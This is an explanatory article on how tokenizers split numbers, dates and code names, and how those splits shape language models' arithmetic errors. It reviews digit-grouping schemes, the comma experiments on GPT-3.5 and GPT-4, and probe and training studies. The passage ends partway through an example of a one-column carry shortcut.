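# How Tokenization Affects Language Models' Errors with Numbers, Dates, Spelling, Code and Structured Data

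## How text and numbers are split into tokens

A language model predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens before the model reads it. A common word usually has its own token, while rarer words, long numbers, dates and variable names tend to be split into several. The splits often ignore meaning. For example, a year may be split after its third digit. Such splits are a popular explanation for models' mistakes in arithmetic, date calculations, spelling and code.

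### From text to the next token

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* uses the example "tiktoken is great!", whose 18 characters the tokenizer turns into six integers: 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. Each integer is the ID of one vocabulary entry. The model has a table with one row per ID, and each row holds the token's embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The IDs carry no meaning, so the model has to learn that "153" is one below "154" from the contexts in which the two occur. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often "153" would have to appear in training before a model could "know" how it differs from "154".

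The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 61 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Every layer updates the list at every token position and mixes in information from earlier positions. The list at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for each entry in the vocabulary (about 128,000 for DeepSeek-V4), then picks one entry as the new token. One run through all the layers, which yields one new token, is a *forward pass*. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts the next pass.

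A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do per token. If its vocabulary has tokens for three-digit groups, it must determine all three digits in a single pass. With one token per digit, it gets three passes, and each pass after the first can use the digits already generated.

Researchers can read properties out of hidden states and embeddings with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained on those lists of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports results from such probes on number tokens in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe scored 99.9 at recovering a number's last digit. For the remainder after division by 3, the score was −3.5, which is no better than guessing. A good score means that the property is present in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.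 Even when the score is bad, a later layer may still compute the property.

*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings for it, from "Non-think" to "Think Max". Each reasoning token requires another forward pass, so reasoning gives the model more computation. It can also compensate for a poor split into tokens, because a model can copy out a long number digit by digit and then work from the copy. Scores with and without reasoning therefore measure different things.

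### Byte pair encoding by hand

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte pair encoding (BPE). As *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes, BPE starts with single characters (in practice, bytes), counts all adjacent pairs in a large body of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them.

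A corpus of eleven lines is enough to show this. The line "in 2024" occurs four times, "in 2025" three times, "by 2024" twice, and "in 20" and "20" once each. The symbol ␣ stands for a space.

| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | "in 2024" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `2` + `0` | 11 | `i` `n` `␣` `20` `2` `4` |
| 2 | `␣` + `20` | 10 | `i` `n` `␣20` `2` `4` |
| 3 | `␣20` + `2` | 9 | `i` `n` `␣202` `4` |
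| 4 | `i` + `n` | 8 | `in` `␣202` `4` |
| 5 | `in` + `␣202` | 7 | `in␣202` `4` |

After five merges, the vocabulary contains the token "in␣202", which combines a preposition with the first three digits of a year. BPE chooses merges only to shorten the encoded corpus, and this token does so.

Real vocabularies are much larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists sizes from 32,016 tokens for CodeLlama (2023) to 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. But plain BPE splits numbers just as haphazardly at that scale. Singh and Strouse found that nearly all three-digit multiples of ten have their own token in GPT-3's vocabulary, while other numbers are inconsistent, so 710 may have one and 711 may not. *Convergent Evolution* reports that GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999. Two numbers of equal length can therefore split in different places, and a model has to learn addition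 across all the resulting patterns.

### Rules that come before the merges

Tokenizer designers limit which merges BPE can make through pre-tokenization, a set of fixed rules that split the text before any merging starts. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) explains that merges cannot cross these splits, so no token can be longer than one of the resulting pieces. The best-known rule, used by most tokenizers including GPT-4o's, forbids tokens that run across a space between words, so "of the" takes at least two tokens however common it is. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) drops this rule for the later merges so that words can join, but it still keeps digits separate from the words around them.

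For numbers the rules differ from maker to maker. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party version of OpenAI's tokenizer software, has the patterns for several model families side by side, and they change the toy example a good deal:

- GPT-3's pattern keeps a whole run of digits together, along with the space in front. "in" and "␣2024" become separate pieces. The first four merges go through as before and the fifth cannot happen. In its place BPE joins "␣202" and "4", the commonest remaining pair, so 2024 gets a token of its own and 2025, for the moment, does not.
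- GPT-4's pattern cuts digits into groups of up to three, counting from the left, and leaves the space outside. "in 2024" becomes `in` `␣` `202` `4`, and no amount of training data can ever attach that 4 to the rest of the year.
- The pattern for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, makes every digit a piece by itself. BPE has nothing left to merge in a number.

The same patterns give these cuts for a number, a date and a line of code:

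| Text | GPT-3 | GPT-4 and Llama 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `8302080` | `8302080` | `830` `208` `0` | `8` `3` `0` `2` `0` `8` `0` |
| `2024-12-05` | `2024` `-` `12` `-` `05` | `202` `4` `-` `12` `-` `05` | `2` `0` `2` `4` `-` `1` `2` `-` `0` `5` |
| `getUserByEmail(id, 1024)` | `getUserByEmail` `(` `id` `,` `␣1024` `)` | `getUserByEmail` `(id` `,` `␣` `102` `4` `)` | `getUserByEmail` `(id` `,` `␣` `1` `0` `2` `4` `)` |

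A token can't be larger than one of these pieces, but BPE can split a piece into several tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer receives 8302080 as one piece and splits it wherever its learned merges end. GPT-4's tokenizer keeps each digit group as a single token because its vocabulary includes all 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits.

Without its hyphens, the date `2024-12-05` becomes `202` `412` `05` under GPT-4's rule, and the middle token combines the last digit of the year with the month. GPT-4o's pattern splits digits the same way but also cuts at capital letters inside a name, so the function name `getUserByEmail` becomes `get` `User` `By` `Email`.

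These rules all leave an ordinary word in one piece, so the merges determine how it is split into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran "antidisestablishmentarianism" through a range of tokenizers. The word becomes nine tokens in Meta's early Llama models, six in GPT-5 and Qwen, and five in Google's Gemini.

### Which models use which scheme

The table below draws on Singh and Strouse for models up to early 2024 and on the Docs.rs patterns for most later ones. For Gemma 2 and for Mistral's newer tokenizer, Tekken, it follows *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026). Docs.rs lists GPT-4's three-digit pattern for Tekken, whereas *TokSuite* records single digits. Anyone running an experiment on a particular model should therefore check its actual tokens first.

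| Scheme for numbers | Model families |
|---|---|
| Learned by BPE, no digit rule | GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1, OLMo (2024) |
| Groups of up to three, left to right | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o to GPT-5, gpt-oss, Llama 3, DeepSeek V3, R1 and V4 |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral (2023), Mistral's Tekken, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 2, LLM-jp-4 |
| Undisclosed | Recent Claude models |

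Neither of the two main schemes is plainly better. Splitting numbers into groups of three digits keeps sequences short and matches how people write thousands, but Altıntaş and colleagues point out that it doesn't match how people write dates. Splitting them into single digits divides all numbers of the same length in the same way, but it uses one token per digit, so long numbers take many tokens and the token count reveals a number's length. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 99 and 100 as one token each in Llama 3, but as two and three tokens respectively in Gemma and Qwen. If Qwen treats 100 very differently from 99, the extra token may be the reason, but a similar difference in Llama 3 must have another cause.

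Documentation of how recent models split numbers is uneven. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer apart from a few special tokens, so it still groups digits in threes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean, states that its tokenizer splits numbers into individual digits. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers as open software. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, the o-series reasoning models and the open-weight gpt-oss all share one of these tokenizers, and they list no other models that use it. For Gemini and xAI's Grok, they give token counts, which are not enough to determine how those models split numbers.

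Anthropic does not disclose how its current Claude models split text, but it lets users check how many tokens a text contains. Meister used these counts to approximate Claude's rules, warning that the real ones are not definitively known. The counts can distinguish single digits from groups of three, but they can't show whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, because 830|208|0 and 8|302|080 are both three tokens.

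Tokenizers also change between Claude versions. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7 has an updated tokenizer, which produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). Claude Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, and Willison cites a figure of about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. In the blog post *opus 4.7* (2026), one user measured no change in token counts for digits and whitespace between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 51% more tokens for names like getUserByEmail. If these measurements are right, a finding about code on an older Claude model may not hold for its successors, even where a finding about arithmetic does.

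### What would show that the split causes an error

If a model answers questions about 2024-12-05 correctly but makes mistakes with 20241205, an obvious possible cause is the token `412`, which combines the last digit of the year with the month. But the difference could also arise because the hyphenated form is probably more common in the training data, or because it gives the model twice as many tokens to compute on.

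An experiment on tokenization has to hold the content fixed and change only the tokens. One way is to give a trained model the same number split differently, for instance by adding separators. This keeps the training data and model size the same, but it changes how familiar the format is to the model and how many tokens the number takes up, so both need controls. Singh and Strouse used commas to force right-to-left grouping in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tried unusual separators (8#302#080) to control for familiarity, and padded the ordinary version with extra tokens to control for token count.

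The other way is to train the models oneself. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 differ in architecture, training data and length of training as well as in their tokenizers, so nobody can tell which difference produced a gap in scores. They therefore trained a set of models that differ only in their tokenizers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) did the same with small models for three-digit addition. Experimenters must still choose whether to train the models on equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of text, because a tokenizer with longer tokens covers more text in the same number of training steps.

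Correlations are much easier to obtain, but they can mislead even when the models differ only in their tokenizers. Meister trained and compared 29 such language models. Those whose tokenizers broke up more of the names in program code were worse at predicting ordinary text, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.57 on two sets of text. But the tokenizers were also built with different learning algorithms, and among the 19 that used plain BPE, the correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.17. Meister calls this preliminary evidence that the choice of algorithm caused both the fragmentation and the worse predictions.

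Experiments also need to account for model size, since a large model may correctly process a split that causes errors in a small one. Even a well-controlled experiment on the tokens doesn't explain how the model produces its answer. If a probe recovers the year 2024 from the hidden states over `202` and `4`, the network has combined the two tokens into a representation of the year. To find out whether the answer depends on that representation, an experimenter has to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

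## Adding long numbers with and without commas

The best-known evidence that a bad split causes errors comes from addition. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same sums with and without commas, and both models made far fewer mistakes with commas. Their tokenizers normally group digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. A comma is always a separate token, so writing 8,302,080 makes the groups start from the right, as 8, 302 and 080.

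Their main example is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Leaving out the commas themselves, the tokens are:

| | Plain digits | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | `830` `208` `0` | `8` `302` `080` |
| Second addend | `352` `945` `6` | `3` `529` `456` |
| Sum | `118` `315` `36` | `11` `831` `536` |

With commas, the model can get each token of the sum from the two tokens above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. (In other sums there may also be a carry from the group to the right.)

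Without commas, this doesn't work. Adding the tokens in each column gives 1182, 1153 and 6, which become 1183, 153 and 6 after the carry. But no token can hold four digits, and the sum has one more digit than the addends, so its tokens cover different place values from theirs. The model has to write `118`, then `315`, which joins the last digit of 1183 to the first two digits of 153, and then `36`.

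### The experiment

Singh and Strouse used commas to control the grouping because OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens. They chose addends of seven to nine digits because numbers of these lengths form three groups whether the grouping starts from the left or the right. They tested 90 random problems, ten for each combination of lengths. Each prompt included one to eight solved examples in the same format before the problem.

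With eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the plain problems right and 97.8% of those with commas, so its errors fell from 22 to 2. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%, or from 14 errors to 1. Both models were the March 2023 versions. The number of examples mattered much less than the commas. With a single example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% on plain numbers and 95.6% with commas. Singh and Strouse used eight examples in their later tests to give the plain format its best chance.

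### Ruling out familiarity and extra computation

People usually write large numbers with commas, but the format's frequency in training text can't explain why commas improve accuracy. Singh and Strouse replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash sign, giving GPT-3.5 numbers like 8#302#080. Very little training text looks like that, yet the choice of separator made little difference to accuracy.

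Commas also add tokens to both the problem and the answer, which gives the model more computation before it has to produce the last digits. Singh and Strouse tried to provide this extra computation without changing the grouping, in two ways:

- They put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. This lengthened the whole prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, compared with 247 for the comma version.
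- They put commas where the left-to-right groups end, as in 830,208,0 + 352,945,6. This prompt has exactly as many tokens as the one with ordinary commas.

Neither change brought accuracy anywhere near the level with ordinary commas, and the misplaced commas often lowered it.

Each of these controls has a weakness. The spaces add tokens to the problem but not to the answer. The number 830,208,0 looks like a typing error, and GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" it by adding zeros at the end. But Singh and Strouse also tried the other separators in the left-to-right positions, with similarly poor results. A number like 830#208#0 is about as strange as 8#302#080 and has the same number of tokens, so the two differ only in where the groups begin and end. This comparison is the experiment's strongest evidence that the grouping itself matters.

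### Where the errors occur

To see what was going wrong, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems, with 100 for each possible combination of addend and answer lengths from seven to nine digits. In 400 of them, the answer was longer than both addends.

| Format and type of problem | Problems | Errors | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas, all problems | 1,300 | 25 | Off by one (24) |
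| Plain, answer as long as the longer addend | 900 | 56 | Off by one (53) |
| Plain, answer longer than both addends | 400 | 367 | Fourth digit wrong (365) |

Accuracy on plain numbers was about 94% when the answer was no longer than the longer addend, and 8.25% when it was longer. For these longer answers, the first three digits were always right, and the fourth was wrong in all but two of the failures. In those two, the answer had the wrong length or wasn't a valid number. In 11831536, the fourth digit is the 3 at the start of `315`. It is the last digit of 1183, the sum of the two leading groups, but it doesn't fit into the first token, `118`.

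GPT-3.5 seems to have been guessing this digit. Singh and Strouse found that in about half of the failures, the correct token was among the model's five most probable tokens at that point, as one would expect from a random choice among ten digits. The model was also just as uncertain when it got the digit right as when it got it wrong. Singh and Strouse suggest that it works out the last two digits of the token and picks the first more or less at random, with a slight preference for values close to the right one. A random pick would be right 10% of the time, which is close to 8.25%.

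An answer can only be longer than both addends if there is a carry out of the leading digits, so perhaps these problems are just harder. The comma results rule this out. The same 400 problems include the same carries, and with commas GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors on the entire set of 1,300. In the remaining problems, accuracy didn't depend on the number of carries either. Nor was the model simply replacing rare tokens with common ones: in the plain format, the wrong token was more common than the right one in 56% of errors, only slightly more than half. (This estimate uses the order in which BPE learned the tokens as a stand-in for how common they are.)

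The table also shows that not every misalignment is harmful. In 600 of the 900 easier plain problems, the addends have different lengths, so their groups don't line up. Even if all 56 errors were in those 600 problems, accuracy on them would be over 90%. GPT-3.5 couldn't handle problems where the answer's groups didn't line up with those of either addend.

Nearly all the off-by-one errors were in the last digit of a token, the digit that changes if there is a carry from the group to its right. The model writes from left to right, so it has to write this digit before the digits that produce the carry. In each case, the correct token had the second-highest probability.

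### Restating the problem

A model can also regroup the digits itself by first rewriting the problem with commas. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 solved examples that did this, such as answering "3790206+6739555=" with "3,790,206+6,739,555=10,529,761". When GPT-3.5 followed the pattern, it did nearly as well on problems without commas as on problems that already had them. It did better with more examples because it followed the pattern more consistently.

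The improvement might have come just from writing the answer with commas. To check this, another test used examples with plain problems and answers with commas, but no copy of the problem in between. These examples helped less than the ones that included the copy.

The example sum shows a likely reason. To write the token `831`, the model has to add 302 and 529. In the plain problem, each of these numbers is split across two tokens. The first two digits of 302 are in `830` and the last is in `208`, while 529 is split between `352` and `945`. The model would have to regroup the digits and add them in the same forward pass. If it copies the problem first, it has already regrouped the digits by the time it writes the answer, and can read `302` and `529` as single tokens. Singh and Strouse conclude that GPT-3.5 can convert between groupings in writing but doesn't do so internally.

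They also tried the reverse, with commas in the problems but not in the example answers. After one example, GPT-3.5 left out the commas only 13.3% of the time. After eight examples, it left them out 98.9% of the time, but its accuracy was lower. Mismatched digit groups therefore caused errors in both directions. These results don't show whether the split of the input or of the output matters more. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* examines that question with small models.

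### Regrouping digits in newer models

Singh and Strouse repeated the main test on five more OpenAI models. For the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the gap between the two formats was as large as before. For GPT-4 it shrank considerably between March and June, then grew again in the November preview of GPT-4 Turbo. In the newer models, too, most of the gap came from answers longer than both addends. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the bad grouping, and that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model or explained what changed between versions.

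With open models, experimenters can change the tokens without changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that normally groups digits from the left. Grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. This test avoids both problems with the comma experiment. A ten-digit number has four tokens in either grouping, so the model got no extra computation from the input. Familiarity should have favored the usual grouping, because the model had never been trained on the new one.

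Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes a similar test on the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct. Averaged over numbers of different lengths, addition accuracy rose from 69.9% to 79.1% with right-to-left groups. Accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly. After a few examples, the model also wrote its answers in right-to-left groups, although it had been trained only on left-to-right groups. But when Hugging Face split the numbers into single digits instead, accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer, so using smaller groups is not enough to improve accuracy.

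The advantage of right-to-left grouping also varied with the length of the numbers, in a pattern that repeated every three digits. It was largest when the addends' length was two more than a multiple of three. When their length was a multiple of three and the answer needed an extra token, left-to-right grouping was slightly better. In 999 + 111 = 1110, for example, each addend is a single token either way, and only the answer's grouping changes, from `111` `0` to `1` `110`. So changing the grouping of the answer alone didn't help here, much as with GPT-3.5.

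Singh and Strouse's error analysis couldn't have revealed this exception. No answer in their set of 1,300 problems had more than nine digits, so whenever an answer was longer than both addends, the addends had seven or eight digits and ended in a short token. Their original 90 problems included only ten sums of two nine-digit numbers, too few to show the exception. Longer answers may cause errors mainly when the addends end in such short tokens, which would make the misalignment problem narrower than their results suggest.

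### Commas in commercial models of 2025

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested number formats on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, without tools and without asking for written reasoning. Their 336 problems covered all four arithmetic operations and included decimals, with operands of one to eight digits. Some of the models were at least as accurate with ordinary commas as with plain digits. This result is much weaker than the one from 2023, but the test was also less suited to finding the effect, because numbers of up to three digits have the same tokens in either format and only some of the additions have an answer longer than both operands.

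Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on numbers with any kind of separator. Its tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so commas add tokens between the digits without improving how they are grouped. Reddy and colleagues think tokenization probably contributed to the low scores but can't fully explain them.

Reddy and colleagues also found that unfamiliar separators reduce accuracy. Replacing the commas with thin spaces (922 436.38 instead of 922,436.38) leaves the groups of digits unchanged, but in their statistical model it lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 60%. GPT-3.5 did well even with hash signs, most likely because its prompts included up to eight solved examples in the same format, while most of the prompts in the newer study had none. When Reddy and colleagues added two examples and asked for answers in the same format as the problem, performance rose by 20–60%.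 The earlier control still shows that the grouping matters, but someone who uses an unusual separator without examples can't expect the same improvement.

Putting separators between all the digits can make addition less accurate than using none. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on additions of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The model's accuracy was 85.9% in the normal format and 56.3% with a vertical bar between neighbouring digits. The two formats used different random problems, and the scores combine answers with and without written reasoning, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

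### A three-digit rhythm in the errors

The broadest test of addition on 2025 models, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), used only plain numbers. It gave seven systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits, 100 pairs for each length, and asked for just the answer. Most models were already making mistakes at 20 digits, and all of them got much worse as the numbers grew longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

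GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the addends was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end when the digits are grouped from left to right. Even at these lengths, about three in five random sums of this kind have an answer with an extra digit, so the answer's groups often don't line up with those of the addends. Like Llama 3, GPT-5 seems to handle this misalignment better when the addends consist only of full groups.

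In many of the errors, the model added the numbers as if one of them had been shifted by one or more digits, which Bie and colleagues call misalignment. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but an answer starting with 567900 counts as a misalignment because 5555550 + 123456 starts with those digits. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the most common shift was three digits, the length of a full token. In the Gemini models and Google's open model Gemma 3, which tokenize each digit separately, it was one digit. The frequency of misalignments also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the single-digit models.

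These patterns are good evidence that tokenization affects the kinds of errors the models make. But the single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so the patterns don't show that three-digit tokens make models worse at addition. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce such errors, and that mixing tokens of different lengths cancels part of the benefit. They didn't regroup any numbers, and the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

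The other common type of error has less to do with tokens. The model gets a carry wrong where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10, so that a carry is only just avoided or only just needed. This accounts for most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. About a fifth of columns are this close to the threshold. The errors look largely independent of one another, so if the chance of error in each close column is *p*, the chance of getting *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance of error per column, a model would get all of 15 close columns right about 86% of the time. Models would therefore still make mistakes on long sums even if the groups lined up perfectly.

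### Reasoning, code and the choice of tokenizer

Written reasoning can reduce errors, though the effect was modest in Dalton's tests. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got 86.9% of its sums right when the prompt asked for just the answer, and 93.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The comparison excludes problems on which the model failed to finish one of its two responses, and most of those had six-digit numbers. Two versions of the model from earlier training stages showed no significant gain.

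Running code works better. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually added the numbers with a short Python script when it could. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Digit grouping therefore probably matters most when a model has to answer immediately. The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how much commas still help newer models that answer without reasoning or tools.

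Model makers could avoid the need for commas by grouping digits from the right in the tokenizer. A July 2024 blog post, *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, described left-to-right grouping as the industry standard, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4 still use it. But changing an existing model's tokenizer isn't clearly an improvement. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (2026) tested three alternatives to standard BPE, one of which transferred a trained model to a tokenizer with controlled digit groups. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability. Singh and Strouse had called for a different experiment, which would compare versions of the same model trained from scratch with different ways of splitting numbers.

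## Three-digit addition: what the model must compute for each token

The comma experiments did not show whether the way the problem is split into tokens matters more than the way the answer is split. In September 2026, Tanja Baeumel and two colleagues argued in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the split of the answer is mainly what matters. The tokenizer determines how much of the answer a model must produce in each forward pass, and therefore what it has to learn, although most researchers treat tokenization as a way of preparing the input.

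In the example 347 + 231 = 578, Llama 3 uses three-digit tokens, so it receives four tokens (`347`, `+`, `231` and `=`) and has to produce `578` in a single pass. Gemma 2 uses single-digit tokens, so it receives eight tokens and produces `5`, `7` and `8` in three passes.

This also affects training, which adjusts a model to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. With whole-number tokens, the loss depends only on the probability of `578`. If the model strongly favors `579`, the two correct digits don't lower the loss, and the loss doesn't show which digit is wrong. With single-digit tokens, each digit has its own loss.

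A random guess at the full answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right whether the model picks one token from 1,000 or three single-digit tokens in a row, because (1/10)³ = 1/1,000. But a model with single-digit tokens can improve one digit at a time.

### Splitting the input and the output separately

A language model normally uses the same tokenizer for reading and writing. To separate the two, the researchers trained small models from scratch on additions with sums of up to 999. Each model had four layers, 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary with a token for every whole number from 0 to 999. These tokens include the ten digits, so the researchers could write the problem in single digits and the answer as one token, or the other way round.

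They also wrote all numbers backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Carries pass from the units to the tens to the hundreds, so a model that writes the units first never needs a carry from a column it hasn't reached. When each number is a single token, the reversal only changes which token stands for which number.

The experiment had four versions, one for each combination of input and output split. For each version, the researchers trained models from ten random starting points with 18 combinations of training settings, 720 models in total. They compared learning curves for one of the 18 combinations. With either kind of input, models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably. The researchers concluded that performance depends on how the output is split and hardly at all on how the input is split.

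Their accuracy figures don't fully support this. For later tests, they selected the most accurate saved copies of the models, five per version with reversed digits and four with digits in the normal order. These are the average accuracies on problems that the models hadn't seen in training:

| Input | Output | Reversed digits | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
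| Single digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.899 |

With reversed digits, models had an accuracy of 0.853 when both input and output used whole numbers. Changing only the input to single digits raised accuracy to 0.989, and changing only the output raised it to 0.986. The input format therefore mattered about as much as the output format, and accuracy was poor only when both used whole numbers.

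The errors suggest that models using whole-number tokens have trouble learning which digit each token ends in. The models that used these tokens for both input and output got 96.4% of the hundreds digits right, 92.2% of the tens and 85.7% of the units. Nearly every wrong answer had a wrong units digit, even though that digit never depends on a carry. Nothing about the token `347` shows that it ends in 7, so a model has to learn the last digit of each of the 1,000 tokens from examples. Single-digit input provides the last digit directly, and single-digit output probably makes it easier to learn because the units digit has its own loss.

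The results in the normal order fit the researchers' argument better. Models that wrote single digits reached 100% with either input. But among those that wrote whole numbers, the input still made a difference of almost six percentage points.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The accuracy figures come from the best few models of each version, so they show what each version can achieve but not how reliably it does so. The learning curves come from a single setting with a learning rate of 0.0001. In the two mixed versions, all ten of the best models with reversed digits used a rate ten times higher, so that setting may have suited those versions badly.

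### Learning place value from whole numbers

A larger experiment also suggests that the way numbers are tokenized in the input affects how quickly a model learns addition. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 53 million parameters on web text mixed with addition problems. A model reached 90% accuracy on new additions of two-digit numbers 6.6 times sooner with single-digit tokens than with whole-number tokens.

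This change affected both the problem and the answer. But Hong and colleagues got a model to learn about as fast with whole-number tokens by adding a second training objective. It pushed the model's hidden states for the numbers towards a kind of helix, in which the last digit is easy to read. The model still had to write its answer as one token. This suggests that learning had been slow mostly because the model had to work out that 47 means four tens and seven units, rather than because it had to produce the whole answer at once. When they applied a similar objective at the position where the model produces the answer, learning got worse.

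The factor of 6.6 may be too high, because Hong and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate for the ordinary whole-number model in that comparison. With tuned rates and numbers of up to three digits, models of the same size reached 90% accuracy 3.7 times sooner with the helix objective. Hong and colleagues didn't repeat the single-digit-token test under those conditions.

Even with a separate loss for each digit, a model may not be able to learn each digit separately. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained models with 10.6 million parameters and single-digit tokens to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models learned faster when the answer was written in the normal order than when it was written backwards, even though writing it backwards makes each carry available when the model needs it. In both orders, they learned the highest digit first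 and the units last.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the patterns that are easiest to find in the training data. Large addends tend to have large sums, so the first digit of any one addend gives some information about the answer's first digit. An addend's last digit gives no information about the answer's last digit unless the model also uses the last digits of the other three.

In another test, they kept the reversed answers but removed the loss for the thousands digit. The models then failed to learn the other three digits, including the units digit, which still had its own loss and didn't depend on any carry. Error rates on these three digits stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing. Adding four numbers is harder than adding two, so the result may not apply to two-number addition.

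### What the model has computed before it answers

If training rewards a model only for the next digit, that training does not directly encourage it to compute later digits in advance. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* calls this the *minimal computation hypothesis* and tests it by training linear probes to read the digits of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model generates the answer.

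With reversed digits, the results were as expected. In models that wrote single digits, the probes could read the units digit, which comes first, but scored close to the 10% chance level on the tens and hundreds. In models that wrote whole numbers, all three digits became readable by the last layer. This was true for both kinds of input.

With digits in the normal order, the model has to write the hundreds digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from the tens. Later digits did become more readable in the models that wrote single digits:

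| Input | Digit | Reversed order | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Single digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

Training still rewarded only one digit at a time, but to get the hundreds digit right, the models needed to know whether the columns to its right produced a carry. They didn't need the exact tens digit, which may be why that digit was only partly readable.

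The table also shows that a linear probe could recover the later digits far more easily from models that read each number whole, even though both groups of models wrote single digits and answered every test problem correctly. So how the output is split into tokens doesn't fully determine what a model computes in advance, or at least how easily a linear probe can recover it.

### Looking one digit ahead

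Full-sized models with single-digit tokens also compute only part of the answer in advance, and this causes errors. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested two such models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, along with Llama 3 8B, which uses three-digit tokens. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, probes could partly read the tens digit but recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time. In Llama 3, probes could read all three digits.

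Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models use a shortcut. To determine whether a column receives a carry, they use only the digits in the next column to the right. This usually works. In 147 + 293 = 440, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 13. The tens produce a carry whatever the units are, so the first digit of the answer is 4.

In 147 + 255 = 402, the shortcut fails:

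1. The hundreds digits again add up to 3, so the answer starts with 3 or 4.
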